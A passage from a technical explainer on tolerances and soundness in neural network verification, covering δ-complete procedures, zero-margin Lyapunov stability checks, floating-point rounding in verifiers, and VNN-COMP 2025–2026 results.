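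C can grow exponentially with depth, but as in the argument by Bournez and colleagues, the number of extra digits needed grows only in proportion to depth. For a robustness query on a box, with known bounds on the weights, the problem is therefore not fundamentally harder under one kind of tolerance than under the other. This argument relies on the overlap between the two permitted answers, so it doesn't carry over to the yes/no version that Isac and colleagues define. It also doesn't establish how large C is for trained networks, where it may be far below the worst case.

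Their construction also differs from δ-weakening when a property has several parts. To express that two outputs a and b are both at least 0, it computes −max(0, −a) − max(0, −b) and requires the result to be at least 0. A tolerance of ε on this result limits the sum of the two shortfalls, whereas δ-weakening limits each one separately. With m parts, a tolerance of δ on each can add up to mδ on the output.

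No later paper appears to settle the question. The closest result concerns convex relaxations, which enclose the possible inputs and outputs of a layer in a convex set. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for every number T, there is a ReLU network for which even the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum. In that setting, however, the error at each layer depends on the region and the weights, while Isac and colleagues ask about an error of fixed size.

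### Scale of the scores

Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 1,000 makes every score and margin 1,000 times larger without changing any classification. It also makes a fixed δ on the margin 1,000 times stricter. On region B, the smallest margin rises from 0.001 to 1, so a verifier with δ = 0.01, which could previously raise a false alarm, now has to prove the property.

Dividing the scores by 1,000 has the opposite effect. The small network's margin is never above 1, so it becomes at most 0.001. With δ = 0.01, every input is then a δ-counterexample, including those the network classifies most clearly. The verifier could return the unperturbed input and still be δ-complete.

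Many classifiers end with a *softmax* layer, which replaces each score s by eˢ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The results are positive and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Ruan and colleagues define DeepGO's analysis for these values and note that it also works for the raw scores. The same tolerance means different things in the two cases. Suppose the required class scores exactly 1 more than each of 999 other classes. Its probability is 0.0027 and each of theirs is 0.0010, a difference of 0.0017. This is a near violation under a tolerance of 0.01 on probabilities, but not under the same tolerance on scores.

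Softmax doesn't remove the dependence on scale either. With two classes, a margin of 0.001 between the scores gives a difference of 0.0005 between the probabilities. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 raises this difference to 0.46.

Gao and colleagues suggest that users choose δ according to the error their system is meant to tolerate. This works for the network that Serrano and colleagues verified, because its output is in metres, so a δ of 0.001 on the final comparison is one millimetre. Classification scores have no unit, so comparing δ with the margin at the unperturbed input is more informative. In the small network, that margin is 1 at x = 0, so δ = 0.01 is 1% of it. After we divide the scores by 1,000, the same δ is ten times the margin, which is far too large.

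### Distance to a true violation

A δ-counterexample has a margin close to 0 or below it, but it need not be close to an input that violates the property. Let δ = 0.01, and consider a network with the margin

F(x) = 0.005 + max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, x − 100).

The margin falls from 1.005 at x = 0 to 0.005 (δ/2) at x = 1, stays there until x = 100, and reaches 0 at x = 100.005. On the region [0, 101], a verifier may return x = 1 even though the nearest true violation is 99.005 away. On [0, 100], it may return x = 1 even though the region contains no violation.

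A Lipschitz constant K of F can't show that a true violation is near a δ-counterexample x. It only limits how fast F can fall, so it implies that any true violation is at least F(x)/K away from x. To show that one is nearby, we need a lower bound on the slope. Suppose that wherever 0 < F ≤ δ, F falls by at least m per unit of distance in some direction that stays within the region. Starting from x, we can follow such directions until F reaches 0. Since F(x) ≤ δ, the path is at most δ/m long, so a true violation lies within that distance.

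In the small network, F falls by 3 per unit of x to the right of x = 1, so every 0.01-counterexample on [−1, 2] is either a true violation or within 0.0034 of one. On region B, the condition fails at the right-hand end, x = 1.333, because F can fall further only outside the region. This is expected, since B contains no violation.

The slope condition is strong. If the smallest margin were above 0 but at most δ, F could not decrease from the point where it reaches that value, so the condition would fail there. Proving the condition for a whole region therefore rules out every case in which both answers are permitted, and "δ-sat" then implies that a true violation exists. For most networks, it is easier to continue the search from the δ-counterexample and measure the distance to any true violation it finds.

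### Reporting a tolerance

Paulsen and Wang give both the value of their δ and the inequality it applies to. Anderson and colleagues define precisely where δ enters Charon but don't give the value they used in their experiments, so a reader can't tell whether all 123 violations they report are genuine or some of the returned inputs have a small positive margin.

To make a tolerance interpretable, a paper needs to report:

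- the value of δ, and whether it applies to the margin, a computed range or every constraint
- for a tolerance on every constraint, the exact encoding of the query, including its intermediate variables and any rescaling, and a bound on the resulting error in the margin
- whether the final comparison uses raw scores or probabilities, and how large the margin is at the unperturbed inputs
- whether the error can affect "verified" answers or only reported violations
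- the actual margin at each returned input, and how many of these margins are 0 or less

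## What if the property holds with no margin?

A δ-complete verifier may answer "δ-sat" for a network that satisfies the property, but the user can then run it again with a smaller δ. For proving mathematical theorems, Gao and colleagues recommend repeating this until the answer is "unsat". If each round also searches for true violations, the procedure settles every query on a closed bounded region unless the smallest margin is exactly 0.

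### Halving the tolerance

The simplest version of the loop starts with some δ and works as follows:

1. Ask a δ-complete procedure whether some x in the region has F(x) ≤ 0. If it answers "unsat", return "verified".
2. Otherwise, take the x that it returns and calculate a narrow interval that is certain to contain F(x). If the upper end is at most 0, return x as a true violation.
3. Otherwise, halve δ and start again.

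Let m be the smallest margin over the region. The program can carry out the first two steps for every δ because F is computable.

If m is positive, the loop must end. Once δ is below m, no input has a margin of δ or less, so "δ-sat" would be wrong and the procedure must return "unsat".

If m is negative, this version may still run forever. On [−1, 2], the small network has true violations from 4/3 to 2, but a δ-complete procedure may return x = 4/3 − δ/6 in every round. The margin there is δ/2, so x is a permitted answer but not a violation. The returned points approach 4/3 but never reach it.

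Kong and colleagues' trick for exists-forall problems solves this. In each round, the program also searches for an x with F(x) ≤ −δ, using a tolerance of only δ/2. Any point it finds satisfies F(x) ≤ −δ/2 and is therefore a true violation, which a sufficiently accurate calculation of F confirms. Once δ is at most |m|, some x satisfies F(x) ≤ −δ, so the search must return a violation.

If m is exactly 0, "unsat" is an incorrect answer to the original question, and no input has a negative margin. The loop can end only if it happens to test an input whose margin is exactly 0 and can prove that it is 0. Exact arithmetic can prove such a tie in a ReLU network, but in a sigmoid network, computing more digits may never be enough to prove one.

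The table shows how many rounds the improved loop needs at most for the small network, starting from δ = 0.01:

| Region | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A = [−1, 1.3] | 0.1 | proof in round 1 |
| B = [−1, 1.333] | 0.001 | proof by round 5, where δ = 0.000625 |
| C = [−1, 4/3] | 0 | may never end |
| [−1, 1.334] | −0.002 | violation by round 4, where δ = 0.00125 |

A floating-point search on C never tests 4/3, just as Charon's search on |3x − 1| never tests 1/3. Phase splitting resolves C immediately, but it has no counterpart for sigmoid networks.

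The region has to be closed. If we remove the point 4/3 from C, the margin is positive at every remaining input and the property holds. But the margin still comes arbitrarily close to 0, so "δ-sat" remains a permitted answer for every δ.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/|m|, but later rounds can take far more computation. With the grid procedure, halving δ doubles the number of points for one input and multiplies it by 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for 784 inputs. A positive margin guarantees an answer eventually, but if the margin is very small, the procedure can take so long that in practice it never finishes, as with a margin of 0.

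### Quasi-decidability

*Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) studies algorithms with the same weakness. It calls a formula *robust* if, for some ε > 0, changing every function in it by less than ε cannot change whether it is true. A class of formulas is quasi-decidable if some algorithm decides every robust formula in the class, though it may run forever on the others.

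For example, "some x in [−1, 1] has sin x = 0" is true and robust, because the graph of sine crosses 0 and a slightly different graph would too. "Some x in [1, 2] has sin x = 1" is true but not robust, because sine only touches 1, at π/2, and changing the equation to sin x = 1.0001 makes the formula false.

A robustness query is robust in this sense exactly when its smallest margin m, the minimum of F, is not 0. Changing F by less than |m| everywhere cannot change the sign of the minimum. If m = 0, adding any positive constant to F removes every violation. This sense of "robust" differs from local robustness, because a network that clearly misclassifies part of a region also gives a robust formula.

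The main theorem of Franek and colleagues covers any single inequality between computable functions on a closed box, so exact verification is quasi-decidable for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth. Their algorithm also runs in a loop, where each round bounds the functions on small pieces of the box and returns "true", "false" or "undecided". If the result is "undecided", the program halves the size of the pieces and runs another round.

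Franek and colleagues' method can also prove that an equation has a solution, which a δ-complete procedure never does. For the equation x = 0 on [−10, 10], a δ-complete procedure can only report that some x has |x| ≤ δ. Their method uses the fact that x is continuous and changes sign between −10 and 10, so it must be 0 somewhere in between. For several equations, they use the *topological degree*, a whole number that generalises the change of sign.

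This works only if there are no equations or at least as many equations as unknowns. The theorem does not apply to a network query that gives every hidden unit its own variable and equation, because the inputs are extra unknowns without equations. Substituting the equations into each other leaves one inequality in the inputs, which the theorem covers. Repeating a constraint can also destroy robustness. On [0, 2], the formula "x − 1 = 0" is robust, but "x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0" is not, because the definition lets the two copies change independently.

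### How often is the margin exactly 0?

For an ordinary robustness query, a margin of exactly 0 is a coincidence. If we add a random number c to the final bias of the required class, the margin rises by c at every input. The minimum margin m becomes m + c, which is 0 for only one value of c. If c comes from a continuous distribution, that value has probability 0. Stored weights can take only finitely many values, so exact ties remain possible, especially if the weights have only a few bits. Adding c also changes the network, so a proof about the new network does not settle the original query.

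Other questions have a zero margin whatever the weights are. Suppose a lender requires that a higher income never lower an applicant's score. The query compares two applicants who can differ only in income, and the score of the one with the higher income minus the score of the other must not be negative. When the incomes are equal, this difference is exactly 0 for every network.

A search for the largest safe radius approaches a zero margin step by step. Given an input x₀, this is the radius up to which every ball around x₀ satisfies the property. As the ball grows, its smallest margin can only fall, and it reaches 0 at the largest safe radius. In the small network with x₀ = 0 and class 1 required, that radius is 4/3. Suppose we know that radius 1 is safe and radius 2 is not, and we repeatedly test the middle of the remaining interval:

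| Radius tested | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1/2 |
| 1.25 | 1/4 |
| 1.375 | −1/8 |
| 1.3125 | 1/16 |

Each step halves the margin's distance from 0, so each query needs about half the tolerance of the previous one. Halving never produces a radius of exactly 4/3, so no query has a margin of exactly 0, and every query has an answer. With δ fixed at 0.01, the eighth query, at radius 1.33203, has a margin of about 0.004, so the verifier may raise a false alarm. The search then keeps 1.328 as its proved radius, which is only 0.005 too small.

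The loss can be much larger if the margin is nearly flat. In the previous section's example, F(x) = 0.005 + max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, x − 100), the largest safe radius around 0 is 100.005, but a search with δ = 0.01 may stop at 0.995. A user can detect this by asking for two radii, one proved safe and one with a true violation. If they are close, the exact value between them rarely matters.

### Lyapunov functions

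Control engineering produces zero margins routinely. Suppose a controlled system moves according to dx/dt = f(x), where x lists quantities such as angles and speeds, and is meant to come to rest at x = 0, its *equilibrium*. A *Lyapunov function* V works like a measure of the system's remaining energy. It must satisfy three conditions on a region around 0:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V decreases along every motion, which means that its rate of change V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) is below 0 for every x except 0

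If such a function exists, the equilibrium is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that a system that starts close enough to it stays close and approaches it over time. A *neural* Lyapunov function is a trained network used as V.

The margin for the Lyapunov conditions is the smaller of V(x) and −V̇(x). Both are 0 at the equilibrium, where nothing moves, so the smallest margin on any region around it is at most 0. Retraining the network cannot change this. For example, if dx/dt = −x and V = x², then V̇ = −2x² and the margin is x². With δ = 0.01, a δ-complete solver may report any x between −0.1 and 0.1 as a near violation, even though V is a valid Lyapunov function. Excluding only the point 0 does not help, because the margin still gets arbitrarily close to 0 nearby.

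### Leaving out a ball

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a controller together with a tanh network for V. A *learner* adjusts both to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states. A *falsifier*, the solver dReal, then searches the whole region for a state with V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If dReal returns a state, the learner adds it to its training set, and the process ends when dReal returns "unsat". A false alarm only adds an unnecessary training example, so it cannot make the final proof wrong.

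To avoid the zero margin, dReal searches only states where the sum of the squares x₁² + … + xₙ² is at least ε. This leaves out a ball of radius √ε around the equilibrium. Chang and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25 during training and then checked the result again with a smaller ε:

| System | Final ε | √ε | Learning time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.04 | 0.2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
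| Vehicle following a path | 0.01 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 0.01 | 0.1 | 6,000 | 458 |

The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds. It is also inconsistent about ε, because ε itself is the radius in the pseudocode. That reading fits the robot better, since the robot's function is valid for states up to 0.5 from the equilibrium, and a training ball of radius √0.25 = 0.5 would have left almost nothing to check.

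Chang and colleagues describe the ball as tiny and the disturbances inside it as physically insignificant. A ball of radius 0.2 is small for the pendulum, whose region has radius 6, but for the robot, a ball of radius 0.1 reaches a fifth of the way to the region's edge. They also relaxed the conditions slightly for the ducted fan and the robot to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so dReal's answer in those cases applies to the relaxed conditions.

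The paper calls the resulting systems provably stable, but a check outside the ball does not prove asymptotic stability. Consider

dx/dt = x·(0.0025 − x²), with V = x².

The rate of change is V̇ = 2x²·(0.0025 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.05. Every condition therefore holds outside a ball of radius 0.1. But a system that starts just to the right of 0 moves away from it and settles at 0.05, so the equilibrium at 0 is unstable, and the check cannot detect this. The check also doesn't cover the condition V(0) = 0, which the training only encourages by penalising V(0)².

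One can still prove a weaker property, that a system starting near the equilibrium never moves more than a distance R away. This follows if there are a radius r < R and numbers β < α such that V is at most β within distance r, V is at least α beyond distance R, and V̇ is below some negative number everywhere beyond distance r. For the system to get from distance r to distance R, V would have to rise from at most β to at least α, but V falls throughout that region. In the example, R = 0.1 and r = 0.06 satisfy these conditions. All three conditions hold with some margin, so a δ-complete procedure with a small enough δ must confirm them.

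### Covering the ball with a local argument

To prove asymptotic stability, one can replace the condition near the equilibrium with an equivalent or stronger one that has a positive margin. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x², then V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴, which is 0 at x = 0. Dividing by x² gives −2 + 2x², which has the same sign as V̇ everywhere except at 0, where it equals −2. Requiring this expression to be negative therefore gives a margin of 2 at 0, where the original condition had none.

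Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, do this for systems with several variables. Their tool splits f(x) into a linear part Ax and a remainder g(x), and uses a standard equation to find a matrix P for which V = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function of the linear part. For the full system,

V̇ ≤ −q‖x‖² + 2xᵀPg(x),

where q > 0 depends on the choice of P. Asking dReal directly whether the last term is small enough produces false counterexamples near 0, because both terms vanish there. But g and its matrix of derivatives Dg are both 0 at the equilibrium, so the mean value theorem bounds the last term by ‖x‖² times the largest value of 2‖P·Dg‖ between 0 and x. After dividing by ‖x‖², it is enough to check that

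2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

for some r slightly below q. At x = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is positive, so dReal can prove the inequality on a small enough region that includes the equilibrium.

The drawback is a smaller region. In the one-variable example, P = 1, q = 2 and Dg = 3x², so the new condition holds only up to about |x| = 0.577, although the system returns to 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1. LyZNet therefore uses the local argument only for the last step of the proof. Let W be the neural function, and choose levels c₁ < c₂. The tool checks that W decreases at or above some fixed rate wherever its value is between c₁ and c₂, that every state with W ≤ c₁ is in a region it has already proved, and that the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the boundary of the search region. Any system that starts in this set then reaches the proved region and converges, and W never has to satisfy a condition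 at the equilibrium itself.

The table gives results for two-variable systems, using networks with two hidden layers of 30 units, on a 2020 laptop. The percentages are presumably shares of all the states from which the system actually returns to equilibrium. The comparison is with sum-of-squares polynomials, an established way to construct Lyapunov functions.

| System | Neural function | Polynomial | Checking time |
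|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 94.8% | 94.1% | 973 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 3 | 85.2% | 70.9% | 442 s |
| Two-machine power system | 82.3% | 18.5% | 3,375 s |

For an inverted pendulum with a fixed linear controller, the local argument alone proved within a millisecond that the system is stable from every starting state. For a system with ten variables on the box [−10, 10]¹⁰, the local check ran for more than twelve hours without a result. After Liu and colleagues divided the system into five parts with two variables each, a similar check took about two seconds.

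The argument needs a linear part that is stable by itself. The system dx/dt = −x³ is stable but has no linear part, so dividing V̇ = −2x⁴ by x² still leaves 0 at the equilibrium. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more general version. There, the motion at distance r from the equilibrium is rᵈ times the sum of a leading part and an error that shrinks with r. The leading part determines the sign of V̇ near the equilibrium, and a solver checks the rest of the region. The paper's experiments use both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

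Other recent work adapts the local argument to different problems. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) expands the trained network itself around the origin and derives a neighbourhood where it must decrease. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the quadratic argument to systems with random disturbances. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) deals with approximate solutions of control equations. It compares the error near the equilibrium with a quadratic lower bound on the cost, so that both shrink at the same rate.

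Leaving out a ball is still common. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does so to avoid numbers too small for the computer to represent. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also does so, but says that the result "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin". It notes that such a check can still establish a practical form of stability under further conditions.

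### When does the exact statement matter?

Gao and colleagues hold that a system hardly counts as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe, and this view can be reasonable for a controller. If a drone stays within 5 centimetres of its intended position and its sensors are no more accurate than that, there is no need to prove that it converges to a single point.

But the argument holds only if a fragile formula describes a fragile system, which is often untrue of Lyapunov conditions. The system dx/dt = −x still converges to 0 if its speed changes by 10%. Yet with V = x², a δ-complete procedure may answer "δ-sat" for every δ, because the tolerance changes the inequality and not the system. Dividing the inequality by x² gives it a comfortable margin without changing the system. Similarly, the lender's requirement has no margin for two identical applicants, because they get identical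 scores, but this does not make the scoring model unsafe.

Mathematical proofs must establish the exact statement. Gao and colleagues concede that one-sided errors are "not directly useful" for theorem proving and rely on the loop instead. But Franek and colleagues point out that purely mathematical theorems are often not robust, in which case the loop may never end.

The same need arises when an engineering argument becomes part of a formal proof. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of Lyapunov's stability theorem, which requires V to be positive around the equilibrium and never to increase along any solution from a permitted starting state. A numerical check that leaves out a ball does not establish these conditions inside it, so the check cannot serve as a proof of stability in Rocq without a separate argument for the ball.

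## What do current verifiers guarantee?

A proof assistant such as Rocq accepts a theorem only after checking every step. Users of fast network verifiers usually have to trust the program instead. For some tools, researchers have proved on paper that the method is sound and complete, but these proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the programs round their results. For other tools, users have only a few sentences that the developers wrote for a competition report.

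### What the developers promise

Ladner and colleagues reprint each team's description of its own tool for the 2026 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the 2025 competition. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou did not take part in either year.

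| Tool | Are "verified" answers sound? | Is the tool complete? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | not stated | not stated | team's description |
| Marabou 2.0 | yes, for piecewise linear functions | yes, for piecewise linear functions such as ReLU | statement in a paper |
| NeuralSAT | yes | yes, for ReLU | proof sketch in a paper |
| PyRAT | yes, even with rounding, on a CPU | yes, for ReLU, "given enough time" | team's descriptions |
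| nnenum | not stated | yes, for ReLU | team's description |
| NNV | only probably, in one of its modes | only where exact analysis is possible | team's description |
| Vibecheck | not stated | implied by the words "decision procedure" | team's description |
| SobolBox | no | no | team's description |

None of these descriptions includes a tolerance δ or a guarantee that the tool will finish within the competition's time limit. The competition stops a tool at that limit and awards no points. PyRAT's guarantee applies only "given enough time", so it can hold however often the tool times out.

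Developers' claims about a verifier can change from year to year. In 2025, PyRAT's developers claimed without restriction that it was sound under rounding, and the tool ran on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU). In 2026, they limited the claim to CPUs and dropped the sentence about completeness, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU. NNV's probabilistic mode draws statistical conclusions from sampled inputs, so its "verified" answers are not proofs. SobolBox's developer calls its "verified" answers unsound because the tool estimates the output range from the most extreme values it finds.

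### Lines around a curve

α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, bounds a network with straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Then

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The tool replaces each undecided ReLU by these two lines, carries the resulting linear bounds through the layers, and adjusts every α to make the final bound on the margin as high as possible. Each choice of α gives a valid bound, so a poor choice costs precision but not soundness.

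The β in the name handles splits. In the branch where a ReLU is active, its input z is at least 0, so F is at least F − β·z for any β ≥ 0. For example, if F = x + 1/2 on [−1, 1] and the branch is x ≥ 0, the lower bound without β is −1/2. With β = 1, x cancels and the bound is 1/2, which proves the property in this branch. The tool adjusts α and β by gradient ascent, which approaches the best bound but may not reach it in finitely many steps. As with interval bounds, completeness would therefore require an exact calculation once all phases are fixed.

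*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch-and-bound to functions other than ReLU. A ReLU has one natural place to split, z = 0, but a sigmoid can be split anywhere. The paper's method, GenBaB, calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. To choose which unit to split, it uses the linear bounds to estimate quickly how much each split would help.

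Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two straight pieces, which the bounding lines match exactly, but a piece of a sigmoid is still curved. On a piece of width w that doesn't contain the inflection point, the gap between the best two parallel bounding lines is at most about 0.012·w², because the absolute value of sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.097. Halving the width divides this limit by four, so repeated halving never brings it to 0. Some zero-margin cases can therefore remain unsettled even if the splits keep narrowing every unit's range.

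Marabou handles sigmoid and tanh by *incremental linearisation*. This method resembles the ksmt calculus but lacks its tolerance, so the search may never terminate. Wu and colleagues claim completeness only for the part of the solver that handles piecewise linear constraints.

### The 2026 results

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks, which ranged from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The table shows the results for eight of the thirteen tools.

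| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Violations | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 (61%) | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 (53%) | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 (41%) | 683 | 695 | 58 |

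α,β-CROWN left 208 queries (6%) without an answer. The totals do not separate timeouts from crashes and "unknown" answers, and the lower percentages partly reflect benchmarks that a tool did not enter.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. It solved only 38 of 60 queries about much smaller image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, the author of that benchmark, deliberately included hard cases. When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about the same classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 5% timed out.

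Three tools solved all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017, some of these queries took Reluplex days. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries in a benchmark about the stability of a drone's controller, while no other tool solved more than nine. These 80 queries cover only rings of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which exclude the equilibrium, where the margin is zero.

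No tool proved any of the 45 properties in the traffic-sign benchmark, although α,β-CROWN found 36 violations. These networks use the sign function, which jumps at 0, so an arbitrarily narrow piece of the input region around the jump can still produce outputs that are far apart.

### Wrong and untestable verdicts

NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one sentence-classification benchmark. Its 963 correct answers there earned 9,630 points, but the penalties subtracted 12,900. The competition counts a negative total as 0, and without these penalties NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

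The penalty count includes both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample. A new tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out.

Two benchmarks specifically test soundness. In *SoundnessBench*, the α,β-CROWN team hid violations that standard searches rarely find. On the benchmark's 60 queries, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN itself gave one. *SAT ReLU* translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, so the correct answers are known. A violation requires a second output y₂ to be at most 0, but y₂ is positive at every input with a coordinate other than 0 or 1. By continuity, y₂ is never negative, so each satisfiable formula gives a query whose smallest margin is exactly 0.

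Four tools nevertheless solved all 100 queries. The only possible violations are lists of 0s and 1s, which a computer stores exactly, unlike the tie at 4/3 in region C. A small tolerance would also be harmless here, because the margin stays well above 0 when the formula is unsatisfiable.

On other benchmarks, nobody can tell whether a proof is correct. The tool ACT answered "verified" on all 200 queries about vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN did. ACT received full points because no tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most queries with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its lead here is weak evidence that it can prove more.

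Stanley Bak's team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck finished second with no incorrect results. Passing thousands of tests is good evidence that the program is sound, but it isn't proof.

### How close must a counterexample be?

The competition checks a claimed violation by running the network on the input the tool returned. Rounding can make the result differ slightly from the tool's, so the organisers have tried several tolerances.

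In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored all results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting outputs that missed the violation condition by up to 10⁻⁶. The choice affected even the tools that had reported a proof:

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For each tool, accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as errors rose, a total of 433. A proof is still correct when the margin is only 0.0000005, because that margin is positive, but a counterexample accepted only because of the tolerance can overrule it.

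The 2026 rules avoid this. The returned input must lie exactly in the region. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment and sort the result into one of three groups:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "verified" receives a penalty.
- If they miss a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but the result cannot be used against other tools. (Another sentence in the rules reserves the regular score for exact violations.)
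- Otherwise, the result is incorrect.

The middle group consists of δ-counterexamples with δ = 10⁻⁴. The small network's smallest margin on the region [−1, 1.33332] is 0.00004, so one tool can earn 10 points for proving the property and another can earn the same for returning x = 1.33332. A δ-complete procedure may likewise give either answer.

The tolerance belongs to the judge, not the verifier, and doesn't guarantee that any tool will stop. As with Charon's δ, its strictness depends on the scale of the scores. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the reference software rounds.

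### When the verifier itself rounds

Rounding in the verifier is a separate problem from rounding in the deployed network. Even if we only want to verify the ideal network over the real numbers, a theorem that assumes exact arithmetic can fail for a verifier that rounds.

Several of these tools use the solver Gurobi, whose default tolerances let a solution violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and let an integer variable differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵. In the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, the output h of an inactive unit must satisfy h ≤ M·d with d = 0. If M = 10,000 and the solver accepts d = 10⁻⁵, the supposedly inactive unit can output 0.1.

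The tolerance in this example enlarges the set of solutions, so it can cause a false alarm, which can be detected by running the network once. Other tolerances can cause a false proof. A solver stops minimising when changing any one variable appears to lower the result by no more than about 10⁻⁶ per unit. If a variable could still move by 10,000, the true minimum may be 0.01 below the reported one. A verifier that treats the reported minimum as exact could then answer "verified" when the smallest margin is slightly negative.

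**Bounds without outward rounding.** A lower bound is safe only if every rounding error pushes it down, and an upper bound only if every error pushes it up. Ordinary arithmetic rounds to the nearest number instead. In region C of the small network, the right-hand end is 4/3, where the margin 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1) is 0. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the nearest number to 4/3 lies slightly below it, and the program calculates

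1 − 3·(1.3333333333333333 − 1) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The calculated margin is above 0, so a verifier that calculates it this way would report a proof even though region C contains a violation. With outward rounding, the verifier would store the next floating-point number above 4/3 and get a margin of −4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so it would correctly not report a proof.

Errors are larger in 32-bit arithmetic, which α,β-CROWN can use. When a unit adds 1,000 products, the result can be wrong by about 0.00006 times the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 100, the error can reach 0.006, six times the margin of region B. A verifier can stay sound by widening each interval by such an error bound, but it then proves fewer properties.

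The termination proofs assume that a program can always cut a piece in two, but floating-point arithmetic limits how small a piece can get. Just above 1, for example, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Once the ends of a piece are neighbouring numbers, its midpoint rounds to one of them, so one of the two "halves" is the whole piece again. The program may then repeat the same cut forever.

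Even with a tolerance δ, floating-point arithmetic can undermine the guarantee of termination. Charon's theorem guarantees an answer once the pieces of the input region are narrower than δ/(2K). With δ = 10⁻⁶ and K = 10, that width is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. The search may still end before the pieces get that narrow, but the theorem no longer ensures that it will end.

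These failures are more than a theoretical concern. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks on which a nominally complete verifier gave wrong answers.

General-purpose program verifiers can model floating-point arithmetic directly, but they cannot yet replace dedicated neural network verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%.

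### Proof certificates

A verifier can also record why its answer is correct, so that the user needs to trust only a much simpler checking program. For a violation, the record is the input that causes it. For a "verified" answer about a ReLU network, the record can consist of linear inequalities that contradict one another.

On region A, [−1, 1.3], suppose the verifier has fixed h₁ as active. The margin is then 4 − 3x, and a violation would have to satisfy

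x ≤ 1.3
−3x ≤ −4.

Adding 3 times the first line to 1 times the second cancels the variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false. The multipliers 3 and 1 are a *Farkas certificate* that no solution exists. In general, a certificate gives each inequality a multiplier of at least 0, chosen so that the variables cancel and the sum is false. By Farkas's lemma, every system of linear inequalities without a solution has such a certificate.

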